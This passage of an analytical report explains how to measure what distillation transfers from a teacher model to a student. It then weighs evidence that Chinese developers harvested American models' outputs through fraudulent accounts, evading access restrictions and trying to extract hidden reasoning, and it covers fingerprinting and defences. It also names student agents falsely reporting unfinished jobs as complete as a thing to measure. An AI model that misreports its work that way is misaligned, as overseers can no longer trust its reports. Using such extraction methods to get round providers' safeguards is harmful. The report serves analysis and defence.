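| Narrow autonomy | Whole jobs with no human help | The success rate is clearly above what the job requires |
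| Parity | A broad set of tests, including recall and unfamiliar puzzles | The student is within a small, preset margin of the teacher in every domain |

**Form.** It is better to show judges samples of the teacher's writing and ask which of two new answers the teacher wrote than to ask which answer they prefer, because preference mixes style with quality. A developer can also measure style directly. Gudibande and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers with its second attempts at the same prompts, which gave a realistic upper limit because ChatGPT's wording varies between attempts. Their student shared 42.5% of its words with ChatGPT's answer, up from 19.5% before training, while ChatGPT's second attempt shared 49.2%. Training therefore closed 77% of the gap in word choice, and it closed 97% of the gap in the use of lists, but it brought no gain on factual questions.

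For an agent, form includes the commands it uses. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a student trained on its trajectories and found that the student had picked up its teacher's whole vocabulary of actions. But the student's successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use, and its failed runs shared 19.3%. This difference of about one percentage point is weak support for the paper's suggestion that copying a teacher's procedure could raise the success rate, and it gives a developer good reason to score form and success separately.

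**Familiar tasks.** The developer sets aside some prompts for testing before collecting any of the teacher's answers. It should split the prompts by source instead of at random, so that bugs from the same project don't appear in both the training and test sets. Passing shows that the student learned from its examples, and failing usually means something went wrong in the data or the training.

**Unseen tasks.** New tasks should differ from the training tasks in structure as well as wording. For a coding model, that could mean unfamiliar projects, another programming language or a kind of fault that the teacher never repaired in the data. People should write the new tasks after the developer finishes collecting the teacher's answers, and should keep those tasks private.

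A student's score may fall on a new test because the test is harder for every model, so a lower score alone doesn't show that transfer has failed. The student coding models in *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) solved 61.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, 57.1% in a version with several programming languages and 36.8% in SWE-bench Pro. To interpret that drop, a developer would also need the teacher's score and the untrained student's score on each test. If training closed 65% of the gap between the untrained student and the teacher on familiar tasks and 60% on new ones, the skill has carried over well, even if the teacher's and student's scores both fell by half.

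A test of **narrow autonomy** gives the student a whole job, the tools it will have when deployed and a limit on time or cost. The student gets no help from a person or from its teacher. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lets its students consult a stronger adviser during training but not during the test.

The developer should record the share of jobs completed without help, the average number of interventions in the rest, and how often the student reports an unfinished job as complete. Hints, corrections and restarts all count as interventions. A job completed after one hint is useful work, but it counts as a failure in a test of autonomy. The intervention rate shows whether the student needs a person once a day or at every step. Some jobs should come from just outside the domain, to find where the autonomy ends.

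High reliability takes many jobs to establish. If a student completes 30 jobs in a row, its true success rate could still be as low as about 90%. To show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time, it would have to complete about 300 in a row.

**Parity.** The last test covers domains missing from the training data. It should include obscure facts, which small student models tend to lack, and unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, for which a developer is less likely to have collected examples. CNAS observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-bench Verified than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, so a test with only one of the two would be misleading. The developer should also compare the models domain by domain, since an average can hide a large deficit in recall.

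A small test can miss a real difference between two models, so finding no significant difference does not establish parity. With 500 questions in a domain and scores around 80%, the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Narrowing that to 2 points takes about 3,000 questions.

### Training the same student without the teacher

A student can improve simply because it has had more training. The most important control is therefore a copy of the same student that trains for as long, on as much data, without the teacher's answers. If C is the control's score, the gap recovered divides into two parts:

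$$G = \frac{S_1 - C}{T - S_0} + \frac{C - S_0}{T - S_0}$$

The first part is the teacher's contribution and the second is what the student would have gained anyway. In the opening example, the student went from 20% to 50% and the teacher scored 80%. If the control reaches 35%, each part is 15 points, a quarter of the initial 60-point gap.

Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) used two controls of this kind in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*. Their teachers were versions of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had specialised in subjects such as chemistry, and their main students started from the original model. In one control, the original model wrote its own reasoning and answers to the training questions. In the other, it also received the correct answer and had to write reasoning that led to it. The students trained on equal amounts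 of filtered data, so they differed mainly in which model had written their training text.

Training sets with equal numbers of trajectories can contain different numbers of steps. Yang, Tao and colleagues gave each student 8,100 successful trajectories from the same tasks, but DeepSeek's trajectories averaged 7.3 turns and Claude's averaged 3.8, so DeepSeek's students saw almost twice as many steps. To check whether length explained the result, the researchers trained students on DeepSeek's longest and shortest successful solutions to the same tasks, and the shortest worked slightly better. They attribute the result to DeepSeek's inspection of files before acting on them. When they removed those inspection steps from what the student learned to imitate, the student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%.

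*From Patches to Trajectories* compares its method with ordinary rejection sampling in two ways. The first comparison uses the same number of trajectories for each method. The second matches compute by giving rejection sampling four times as many attempts by the teacher. The extra attempts did not close the gap between the methods.

An equal-data control can also be too weak. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026), a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, says that a developer without a teacher can have its own model attempt each problem many times, train on the best attempts and repeat. He says this works well but uses more compute. If he is right, a control limited to one round understates what a determined developer could do alone. A second control with the same total budget, including the budget spent on the teacher's answers, would give a fairer comparison. The result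 may depend on the size of that budget, since *Distillation Scaling Laws* showed that ordinary training can overtake distillation at high compute.

### Ability the student already had

The student's score before training often understates its ability. A model may fail a test because it misread the instructions, used the wrong format or answered without reasoning. Training on a teacher's outputs can fix all of these problems. The improvement then looks like a new ability, but it may come from better capability elicitation, which means getting a model to do the best it can.

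Work on weak supervisors gives direct evidence that training can bring out abilities a model already had. After training on GPT-2's labels, GPT-4 showed language skills that GPT-2 could not have taught it, so it must have had them already. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) similarly attributes a strong model's notably poor score when given no examples to the model not yet fully using its ability. As a control, a developer can train the student on answers from a model no better than the student, so that any gain comes mostly from elicitation.

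Prompting takes less compute than training. Before training the student, the developer should test it with worked examples in the expected format, room to reason at length, and the same tools and scaffold it will have afterwards. If the trained student may make several attempts at each problem, the untrained one should get the same number. Suppose the student in the opening example scores 20% with a plain prompt but 38% with a good one. Its rise to 50% after training then recovers 29% of the remaining gap to the teacher instead of half.

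The developer should choose the untrained student's prompt using separate practice questions, because choosing the one that scores highest on the test would inflate the starting score. The developer should choose prompts for the teacher and the trained student the same way, because the comparison will understate the transfer if only the untrained student gets a good prompt.

Researchers can also create a false gain by accident. *Correcting or Continuing?* excluded one of its own experiments because the setup had probably lowered the model's starting score, making a return to normal look like an improvement.

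However, the boundary between elicitation and teaching is unclear. A prompt with three examples teaches a model very little, 800,000 worked solutions could teach it a great deal, and the thousand examples used in *s1* fall somewhere in between. A developer can avoid having to draw the line by reporting the student's score with a plain prompt, with the best prompt, after training on its own correct answers, and after training on the teacher's answers.

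### Dose-response curves

Training the student on several amounts of data shows how its score depends on the teacher's contribution. The amounts should differ by a constant factor, because each extra example usually matters less than the one before. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, part of an online textbook on training language models, lists Stanford Alpaca, from 2023, at about 10 million tokens and OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, at about 10 billion. Amounts of 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens would cover that range.

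In *SWE-Dev*, a coding agent's score rose steadily as the number of trajectories grew, reaching 22.8% with 16,639 of them. The points lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, which corresponds to

$$S(D) = cD^{\beta}$$

where D is the number of trajectories, and c and β are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of the data then multiplies the score by the same factor, 2^β. This cannot continue indefinitely, since no score can exceed 100%, so the curve is unsafe for predicting results far beyond the largest dose.

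The curve can have a different shape at each stage. When Tu and colleagues increased their training set from 50,000 examples to 360,000, the student's score on the kind of tasks it was trained on rose from 19.3 to 32.5. Its scores on other tasks in the same subject stayed flat, and its scores on tasks outside the subject fell slightly. A developer that tested only familiar tasks would have concluded that more data was still improving the model across the subject.

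A curve that rises sharply after a few hundred examples and then levels off suggests that the student mainly learned a format or a habit. A steady rise fits better with learning from the content of each example. Neither pattern is conclusive, and the control needs its own curve, since training on the student's own answers may produce a similar rise.

A small student's scores can change erratically as training data increases. *AgentArk* (2026) trained a single model to reproduce the work of several cooperating agents. A moderate amount of data sometimes helped a 0.6-billion-parameter student, but with more data its scores often stalled or fell, particularly on school arithmetic and medical exam questions. Adding more agents to the teaching group didn't help this student, though it modestly improved an 8-billion-parameter one.

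A developer can vary the strength of the teacher as well as the amount of data, but the evidence conflicts on whether stronger teachers produce better students. *ForkLeft* (2026) found that they produced larger gains in students that generate text by diffusion, which does not write strictly from left to right. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter teacher with a 30-billion-parameter one raised the larger student's average gain from 1.5 points to 3.2. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found no reliable relationship between teacher strength and student performance across many pairs of teachers and students. Yang, Tao and colleagues found that the strongest of their four teachers produced the weakest students.

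One possible explanation is that nearly all of *ForkLeft*'s teachers were Qwen3 models of different sizes, while the other two studies used models from several developers, which differ in writing style as well as ability. So if a student does no better with a stronger teacher than with a weaker one, that is poor evidence that it gained no ability from either.

### Repeated runs and leaked questions

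Chance affects training as well as testing. Two students trained on the same data can score differently because the examples came in a different order, which depends on a random starting number called a seed. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a study of very small students that summarise and label text, found that the seed was a major source of variation on subjective tasks, and it recommends more than three seeds. Its error estimates, which came from resampling the test articles, did not fully capture this variation. Testing one trained student three times measures only the noise in the test, so a developer needs several training runs for both the student and the control.

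The same study shows how hard it is to change one thing at a time. It compared a reasoning teacher with an ordinary teacher of the same size. The ordinary teacher's student did worse on summaries, but the two teachers also tended to choose different labels.

A leaked test question can affect any of the three scores. If the student trained on it, the measured gain is too large. If only the teacher did, the teacher's score is too high and the gap recovered is too low. Gudibande and colleagues removed test prompts that closely resembled a training example, but they could not check what ChatGPT had trained on. A teacher may also pass a memorised solution to the student in its answers, even if the developer never collected the question. Tasks written after both models finished training avoid most of these problems. A sharp drop in scores from older tasks to new ones of equal difficulty suggests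 leakage.

### Experiments that measure the teacher's contribution

According to CNAS, the ideal experiment for a commercial model is to train it twice under identical conditions, once with the distilled data and once without. Outsiders cannot do this because they lack the developer's base model, its own training data and the answers it collected. CNAS adds that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that the result might not hold for newer methods. It recommends smaller controlled experiments as reference points.

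Several 2026 studies come close to that design on a small scale. In *Communicative On-Policy Distillation*, a student trained with the full method scored 59.8 on the paper's own set of long tasks. A version that learned from its own successful attempts, without ever consulting the adviser, scored 52.1, so the adviser contributed 7.7 points. A third version could consult the adviser during practice but skipped the distillation step, and it scored only 47.5 once the adviser was gone. Advice during practice did little for this student until training taught it to reproduce the advice alone.

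*Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* (2026) compares a distilled model with its base model and with models trained by reinforcement learning alone. The distilled model more often tried several approaches to a problem and commented on its own progress. The paper identifies these habits partly by counting words, such as logical connectives. A distilled model could copy these words without reasoning any better, so the counts are more convincing alongside scores on unseen tasks.

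A student's lead over its control can depend on when the two are tested. In a 2026 post, Lambert describes fine-tuning on a teacher's text as the start of a long process, and says that reinforcement learning now accounts for a larger share of final performance than it used to. A student that leads its control by 15 points after fine-tuning may lead by only 3 after both undergo the same reinforcement learning. The teacher would then have done more to save training time than to raise final performance. The lead could also grow if the control succeeds too rarely to learn from its own attempts. A developer should therefore test both models before and after reinforcement learning.

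### Months and compute as units

Gap recovered depends on the test, so people often convert a student's gain into time or computing power. Lag is the time between the frontier reaching a level and a follower reaching it. Suppose frontier models reached 40% on a test in January, 50% in July and 60% the following January. A student that trains in the second January and improves from 40% to 50% has cut its lag from twelve months to six.

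Lag is easy to understand and allows rough comparisons between tests, but it depends on how fast the frontier is moving. If frontier models had taken 24 months to go from 40% to 50%, the same ten-point gain would have counted as 24 months. Lag also describes the past, so a student six months behind may need much more or less than six months to reach the frontier's current level, depending on its developer's resources and whether a better teacher becomes available.

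Compute saved compares the student with ordinary models trained without a teacher. Suppose such models score 50% with a certain amount of pre-training compute and 60% with ten times as much. If distillation takes a model with the smaller amount to 56%, it has saved a factor of

$$10^{(56-50)/10} \approx 4$$

This is useful to a developer short of chips, but the result depends heavily on the test. On a test where ten times the compute adds only 2 points, the same 6-point gain would appear to cut the compute needed by a factor of 1,000. That may partly explain why Epoch AI found such different savings on MATH and GPQA for the students of DeepSeek-R1.

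Epoch AI also warns that its other evidence does not use a common measure. The open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, while OpenAI's mini models seem to need fewer parameters. Neither reduction is easy to convert into compute. Because Olmo 3's developers also made other improvements, Epoch AI treats the sixfold figure as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.

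Training compute leaves out the cost of experiments. A follower that can learn from a frontier model may avoid many failed attempts, which should let it spend more of its research budget on the final training run. A study that counts only the final run could therefore miss much of the benefit of learning from the stronger model. Epoch AI looked for this shift in spending in company accounts, but it had only three companies to compare and found the evidence inconclusive.

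### An invented student

Every number in this example is invented. A developer trains a small model on a stronger model's bookkeeping work. The control model trains on an equal amount of its own filtered work. The starting scores come from the best prompt the developer could find, and each test has 500 items. The score for form is how often judges mistake the small model's answer for the stronger model's, so the highest realistic score is 50%.

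| Test | Before | Control | After | Teacher | Gap recovered | Teacher's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 5% | 7% | 46% | 50% | 91% | 87% |
| Familiar bookkeeping tasks | 40% | 52% | 76% | 88% | 75% | 50% |
| Unseen bookkeeping tasks | 34% | 42% | 58% | 82% | 50% | 33% |
| Whole bookkeeping jobs, unaided | 4% | 9% | 31% | 64% | 45% | 37% |
| Recall of obscure facts | 22% | 22% | 20% | 61% | −5% | −5% |
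| Unfamiliar puzzles | 12% | 13% | 14% | 55% | 5% | 2% |

The last column gives the share of the gap that the student recovered beyond what the control did. With a plain prompt, the untrained student scored only 28% on familiar tasks. Using that score as the baseline would have raised the gap recovered on those tasks from 75% to 80%.

The student has reached the first two stages. On unseen tasks it clearly beats the control, but it recovers only half the gap, compared with three-quarters on familiar tasks. The margin of error for the unseen tasks is about 11 points, so the difference between the two results is probably real. The student has learned some general bookkeeping and some habits that work only on tasks like its examples.

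The student has not reached narrow autonomy in bookkeeping, since it completes only 31% of whole jobs unaided and the developer had required 90%. The other jobs need an average of 1.6 interventions each, mostly when a document is missing. However, the student completed nearly all the jobs that consisted of matching bank statements to invoices. The developer picked out this class after seeing the results, so the success could be luck. To check, the developer writes 300 new jobs of that kind, and the student completes 282 of them unaided, or 94%, with a margin of error of about 3 points. It therefore has narrow autonomy in matching bank statements to invoices, though it is no better than before at recalling facts and barely better at unfamiliar puzzles.

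## How much of rivals' progress came from distillation

There is good evidence that several Chinese AI companies collected answers from American models on a huge scale, but much less evidence of how far this improved their own models. The companies could find out by training a model with and without the collected text, but they have little reason to publish the result. Outsiders have to estimate the effect from the amount of text collected, how closely the Chinese models resemble the American ones, and how far behind they remain. The few available estimates, which rest on little data, suggest that distillation has brought Chinese developers some months closer to the frontier.

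### What the accusers report

The most detailed published figures come from Anthropic, which said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax held over 13 million of these, mainly on agentic coding and tool use. Moonshot AI held 3.4 million, on similar skills as well as data analysis and computer vision. DeepSeek held only about 150,000, and in some of them it asked Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning.

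Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports far larger numbers. The table adds a daily average for each company because the periods differ.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long agentic tasks |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Reasoning |
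| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | Reasoning |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Reasoning, cleaning of training data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Coding sessions, grading of answers |

These totals add up to about 190 million exchanges. Alibaba's total is more than twelve times DeepSeek's, but its daily average is only about twice as high. Anthropic also accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax of setting up a resale service to collect them. Anthropic gives no number for either, so the table leaves out some of the text that Chinese companies obtained.

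In a June letter to lawmakers, Anthropic had given a lower figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June (Uren, 2026, *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*). Adding this to the September figure would count some exchanges twice. If both figures are complete, Alibaba made at least 122 million exchanges in the eight weeks after 5 June, at more than three times its earlier daily rate. Anthropic may instead have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter.

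Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence. For the February cases, it relied on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same users. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its posts summarise this evidence but don't include the records, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, so it has an interest in how people read the figures.

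OpenAI, like Anthropic, has accused a rival. It told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security. Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning but, as CNAS notes, did not say who was behind it.

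The broadest accusation comes from three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, in their joint advisory of 8 September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of extracting data from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

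The advisory is less precise than Anthropic's reports. It gives the amount only as "billions of tokens", which could mean two billion or several hundred billion. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports the same phrase for the amount Z.AI alone took from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Some of the advisory's dates don't fit either. It says that DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, and it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the sources. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before either model existed. The agencies may be thinking of later versions of V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after the period they give. These errors make the advisory a poor guide to which American model contributed to which Chinese one, though they don't show that the accusation is false.

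Chinese researchers have described some distillation openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for a November 2026 article, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In another, Alibaba researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material in languages other than Chinese. These documents confirm that the practice is widespread and has moved from universities into industry. The published projects are small, though, and provide little information about the companies' main models.

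### The Chinese replies

China's commerce ministry denied the agencies' accusations and said that the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. The foreign ministry asked Washington to stop making false accusations. Chinese officials had been more accommodating in private. A US official told Reuters that, at a July meeting in Chengdu, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment.

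Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) gives a fuller reply. It points out that American universities built well-known models such as Alpaca and Vicuna from the outputs of OpenAI's models, and that nobody called this theft. The complaint about double standards is fair, but it is irrelevant to how much Chinese companies gained.

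Its argument about innovation is more relevant. DeepSeek designed new ways for a model to handle long texts with less memory and computation, and a developer can't learn these by imitating another model's answers. Epoch AI also credits DeepSeek with notable inventions. But these inventions mostly explain why DeepSeek's models are cheap to train and run. They don't explain where a model learned to fix bugs or check its own reasoning.

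Fudan also cites Composer 2, a coding model from the American company behind the tool Cursor. Developers found an internal name in the model's responses that pointed to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and the company then admitted building Composer 2 on that model. Cursor says that only about a quarter of the computing work went into the original Kimi model and the rest into Cursor's own training. The case shows that capability also flows from China to the United States. However, Moonshot had published Kimi's weights for anyone to use, so Cursor had the whole model and did not need to imitate its answers.

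### Why volume is not transfer

The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a student learned. In February, Lambert estimated on Interconnects that the exchanges Anthropic had reported totaled 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. The estimate is proportional to the length he assumed for each exchange, 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. He thought this much text could meaningfully improve a model's later training. Olmo 3, which he worked on, used 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, and he thought ten times as much would have been reasonable.

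On the same assumption, the 190 million exchanges reported in September would come to 1.9 to 4.7 trillion tokens, roughly 100 to 240 times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Either the typical exchange was much shorter than assumed, or the companies used most of the text for something other than fine-tuning.

The number of training examples is probably much smaller than the number of exchanges, partly because an agent's work takes many exchanges. Suppose a coding agent calls the model 50 times to fix one bug. The 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would then contain about three million trajectories. If Alibaba kept one in three, it would have a million training examples. That is still far more than the 5,016 used to train the bug-fixing student of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but a model that is already good at fixing bugs gains much less from each example.

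Some exchanges also had other purposes. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek answered some of their own customers' requests with Claude and saved the answers. In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 such requests, equal to about an eighth of the exchanges it made in an average ten days between May and July. Those answers served customers whether or not Moonshot trained on them. Zhipu made over three million exchanges in ten days, mostly to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Those exchanges may have improved existing examples without adding new ones.

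A company can also benefit from Claude without training on its answers. Alibaba used Claude to help build environments for reinforcement learning and to study model designs. This may have sped up Alibaba's research, but a count of training tokens would not measure that effect.

A small number of exchanges also doesn't guarantee a small effect. CNAS argues that Lambert's total, even divided among three companies, would exceed DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning data by orders of magnitude. But the companies' shares were very unequal, and DeepSeek had less than 1% of the exchanges. By Lambert's assumption, that is 1.5 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the 4.3 billion that DeepSeek used to train its six R1 students.

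Lambert expected this amount to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next large model. He was probably right about the data known in February, because DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model to write its own examples. The same amount could greatly improve a small student with no reasoning training, as the R1 students show. Lambert's judgement is now out of date, because the September report attributes 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek in two weeks.

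Anthropic says that in its own research, training on fewer exchanges than these companies collected produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic work. Its report omits how capable the student models were before training. If they were weak, their gains would be little evidence of what Alibaba's best model could learn.

### What the companies' effort implies

A company's willingness to pay for distillation might show how much it gained, which volume can't. CNAS argues that these are skilled, well-funded companies in a fiercely competitive market, and that it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for them to keep distilling if it didn't work. It adds that China's industry for expert-written data and training environments is relatively undeveloped, so Chinese developers may depend on American models for material that American companies can buy. The three US agencies similarly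 infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central to the companies' work.

The companies surely expected the benefit of distillation to exceed its cost, but they need not have expected a large benefit, because the cost may have been low. At $20 per million output tokens, Lambert's 150 billion to 400 billion tokens would cost $3 million to $8 million. Uren reports that Chinese users pay up to 70–90% less than the official price for Claude on the grey market. If the companies got such discounts, they paid between $300,000 and $2.4 million in total. A company would pay that for a modest improvement, or even for an experiment that might fail.

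The September figures are better evidence of a large benefit. Under the same assumptions about price and length, Alibaba's exchanges alone would cost $30 million to $75 million at official prices, or $3 million to $23 million with the discounts. Companies also seem to value the newest models. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. MiniMax would have had less reason to do this if it wanted only routine data cleaning, which many models can do.

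Lambert nevertheless doubted in February that distillation was crucial to Chinese companies' results in later training. He described it as a shortcut to more computing power. A developer that can't buy enough chips can pay for text that another company's chips have produced, but it still has to work out how to use that text without making its own model worse. He also doubted that anyone could easily measure how much distillation reduces the companies' lag.

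Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once served on OpenAI's board, reached a similar view in April. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models and that this gave them at least some benefit. But she thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they could follow so quickly, and considered several other factors at least as important. She and Lambert both wrote before Anthropic reported more than ten times as many exchanges. The new figures are a reason to expect a larger effect than either of them did, but they don't refute the point that a developer needs good engineers, chips and training methods to make use of a teacher.

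A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Part of this disagreement may come from comparing different things, so the US official and the Chinese developers could both be right. Suppose a Chinese developer was ten months behind the frontier two years ago and is now five months behind. In those 24 months, it made as much progress as the frontier made in 29. If it would still be ten months behind without distillation, then distillation accounts for all of the narrowing but only five of the 29 months of progress, or about 17%.

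### Why the models' strengths don't settle it

Outsiders don't have the data to retrain a rival's model without the text generated by American models, and Epoch AI expects such training runs to cost over $1 billion by 2027. Examining Chinese models' strengths is much cheaper, but a developer's own priorities can produce the same pattern as distillation. CNAS gives the example of Chinese models that come close to American ones in coding but lag behind on abstract puzzles. This could be because coding is easy to learn from Claude's outputs, or just as well because Chinese companies put their limited resources into coding because customers pay for it.

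Even when we know which skills a company asked Claude about, it is hard to tell how much distillation improved them. If MiniMax collected agentic coding data and its next model was much better at agentic coding, the improvement could have come from that data or from MiniMax's other work. MiniMax presumably collected the data because it had already decided to improve agentic coding, and it would have devoted its own engineers and chips to the same goal. A more informative comparison would need two skills that a company valued equally, with a teacher available for only one of them.

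Followers can also gain capabilities by other routes, both illicit and legitimate. Toner mentions a 2023 breach in which an attacker obtained information about how OpenAI develops its technology, and a 2026 breach in which hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to American AI companies. Epoch AI notes that several companies reproduced OpenAI's first reasoning model within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Knowing that something is possible can save a follower a lot of work, even if it never trains on the original model's answers.

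Analysts could underestimate distillation because it can also happen indirectly. CNAS points out that once one Chinese company has trained on an American model's outputs, others can train on that company's model. A developer that has never opened an Anthropic account might therefore have a model that learned some of Claude's habits.

### Resemblance, self-identification and fingerprints

When a model's skills are ambiguous evidence of distillation, its text might be more informative. The Hindustan Times reported in October 2026 that Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. Both are reasonable evidence that a model has trained on text from the American models, but false positives can arise in several ways.

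The text may have come from the public web. Since 2022, users have posted huge numbers of conversations with ChatGPT, and any developer that trains on web pages will collect some of them. A model trained on thousands of answers beginning "As ChatGPT" may call itself ChatGPT when asked what it is, even if its developer never sent OpenAI a request. Models can also produce similar wording because their developers train on many of the same websites, books and code.

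The tester may also be using a different model from the one named on the screen. Anyone who tested Kimi or DeepSeek through the companies' own services while those companies were passing requests to Claude could have received Claude's answers. The resemblance to Claude would then be perfect, but it would not be evidence about how Kimi or DeepSeek was trained. Uren notes that grey-market sellers sometimes do the reverse, charging for a frontier model and supplying a cheaper one. Researchers can avoid both problems by downloading a model's weights and running it themselves, but only if the developer has published the weights.

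A technical fingerprint is a pattern that identifies a text's source. A developer could plant one by slightly favouring randomly selected word choices in the answers it sends to suspicious accounts. If another company's later model favours the same choices, that would be hard to explain by shared web data. Because the selection is random, the developer can also calculate how often a model that wasn't trained on those answers would match by chance. But the pattern might disappear if the other company rewrites the answers or follows imitation with a lot of reinforcement learning.

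Hidden traits like those in the subliminal-learning experiments are less promising as fingerprints. They generally transfer only between models built on the same base, and a Chinese company copying Claude usually starts from its own base model.

Even a fairly accurate fingerprint test can mislead if few of the models tested were trained on the teacher's answers. Suppose a test detects 90% of models trained on Claude's answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If half of all models tested were trained on Claude's answers, a flagged model has a 90% chance of being one of them. If only one in ten was, the chance falls to 50%.

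A correct match shows that a model trained on the teacher's text, but not how much that training helped. Style is the easiest thing to copy, as the 2023 imitators of ChatGPT showed. A developer can also benefit greatly without leaving a trace. When Claude grades a student model's answers or removes errors from its training data, as Anthropic says it did for Zhipu and Xiaomi, the student may never train on text that Claude wrote.

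### Estimates in compute and months

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and doubts that distillation could make up for the whole difference. It estimates that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. If the saving were threefold, a company with a tenth of a leading company's compute would perform as if it had about a third. Epoch AI thinks the saving could be much larger for a company that wants only a few narrow skills.

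This assumes that the follower can use the best models, but frontier companies can keep their strongest ones for themselves or for selected customers. It also assumes that the follower has its own systems for reinforcement learning. The evidence comes mostly from small students with much stronger teachers, so a company whose model is already close to the frontier may save less.

The Hindustan Times reports that researchers put Chinese AI about three to six months behind the best American models, and that Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, believes the gap could almost double without distillation. By his estimate, then, distillation could account for nearly three to six months of progress. The article doesn't explain how he arrived at this, and the answer depends on whether companies could replace the distilled text with data from their own models, perhaps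 at greater cost.

A simple conversion shows whether the two estimates are compatible. If distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of s, and the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the saving in months is

$$m = 12 \times \frac{\log s}{\log g}$$

Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra chips. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a threefold saving equals 5.7 months of growth and a fivefold saving equals 8.4 months. At that rate, a saving of three to six months would correspond to a factor of 1.8 to 3.2. The estimates are therefore broadly compatible, with Khan's at the lower end. But the growth rate is an assumption, and if it were fourfold a year, the threefold saving would equal 9.5 months.

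Changes in lag over time don't show how much distillation contributed either. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the lag of open-weight models as roughly constant, and suggested that the capability gap between American and Chinese models had changed little because the compute gap had changed little. If that is right, distillation may still have helped Chinese companies keep pace with the frontier. That would be a substantial benefit, but it wouldn't appear as a change in lag.

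### What the autumn 2026 defences could show

American companies have since made distillation harder, which could provide better evidence than any of these estimates. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), early evidence suggests that new measures have reduced the data collected by distillers by around 90–99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* specifies that this figure is for reasoning tokens, so the collection of ordinary answers may have fallen by less.

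OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports a similar change. In the company's internal tests, simulated attackers recovered the hidden reasoning of GPT-6 Astra 54.0% of the time, but that of GPT-6.2 Astra, which had newer safeguards, only 0.2% of the time. This measures how well the defence works against OpenAI's own testers, while Anthropic's figure is an estimate of what real distillers obtained. Anthropic measured only its own platform, and KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that no independent auditor has confirmed the result and that distillers may have moved to other providers.

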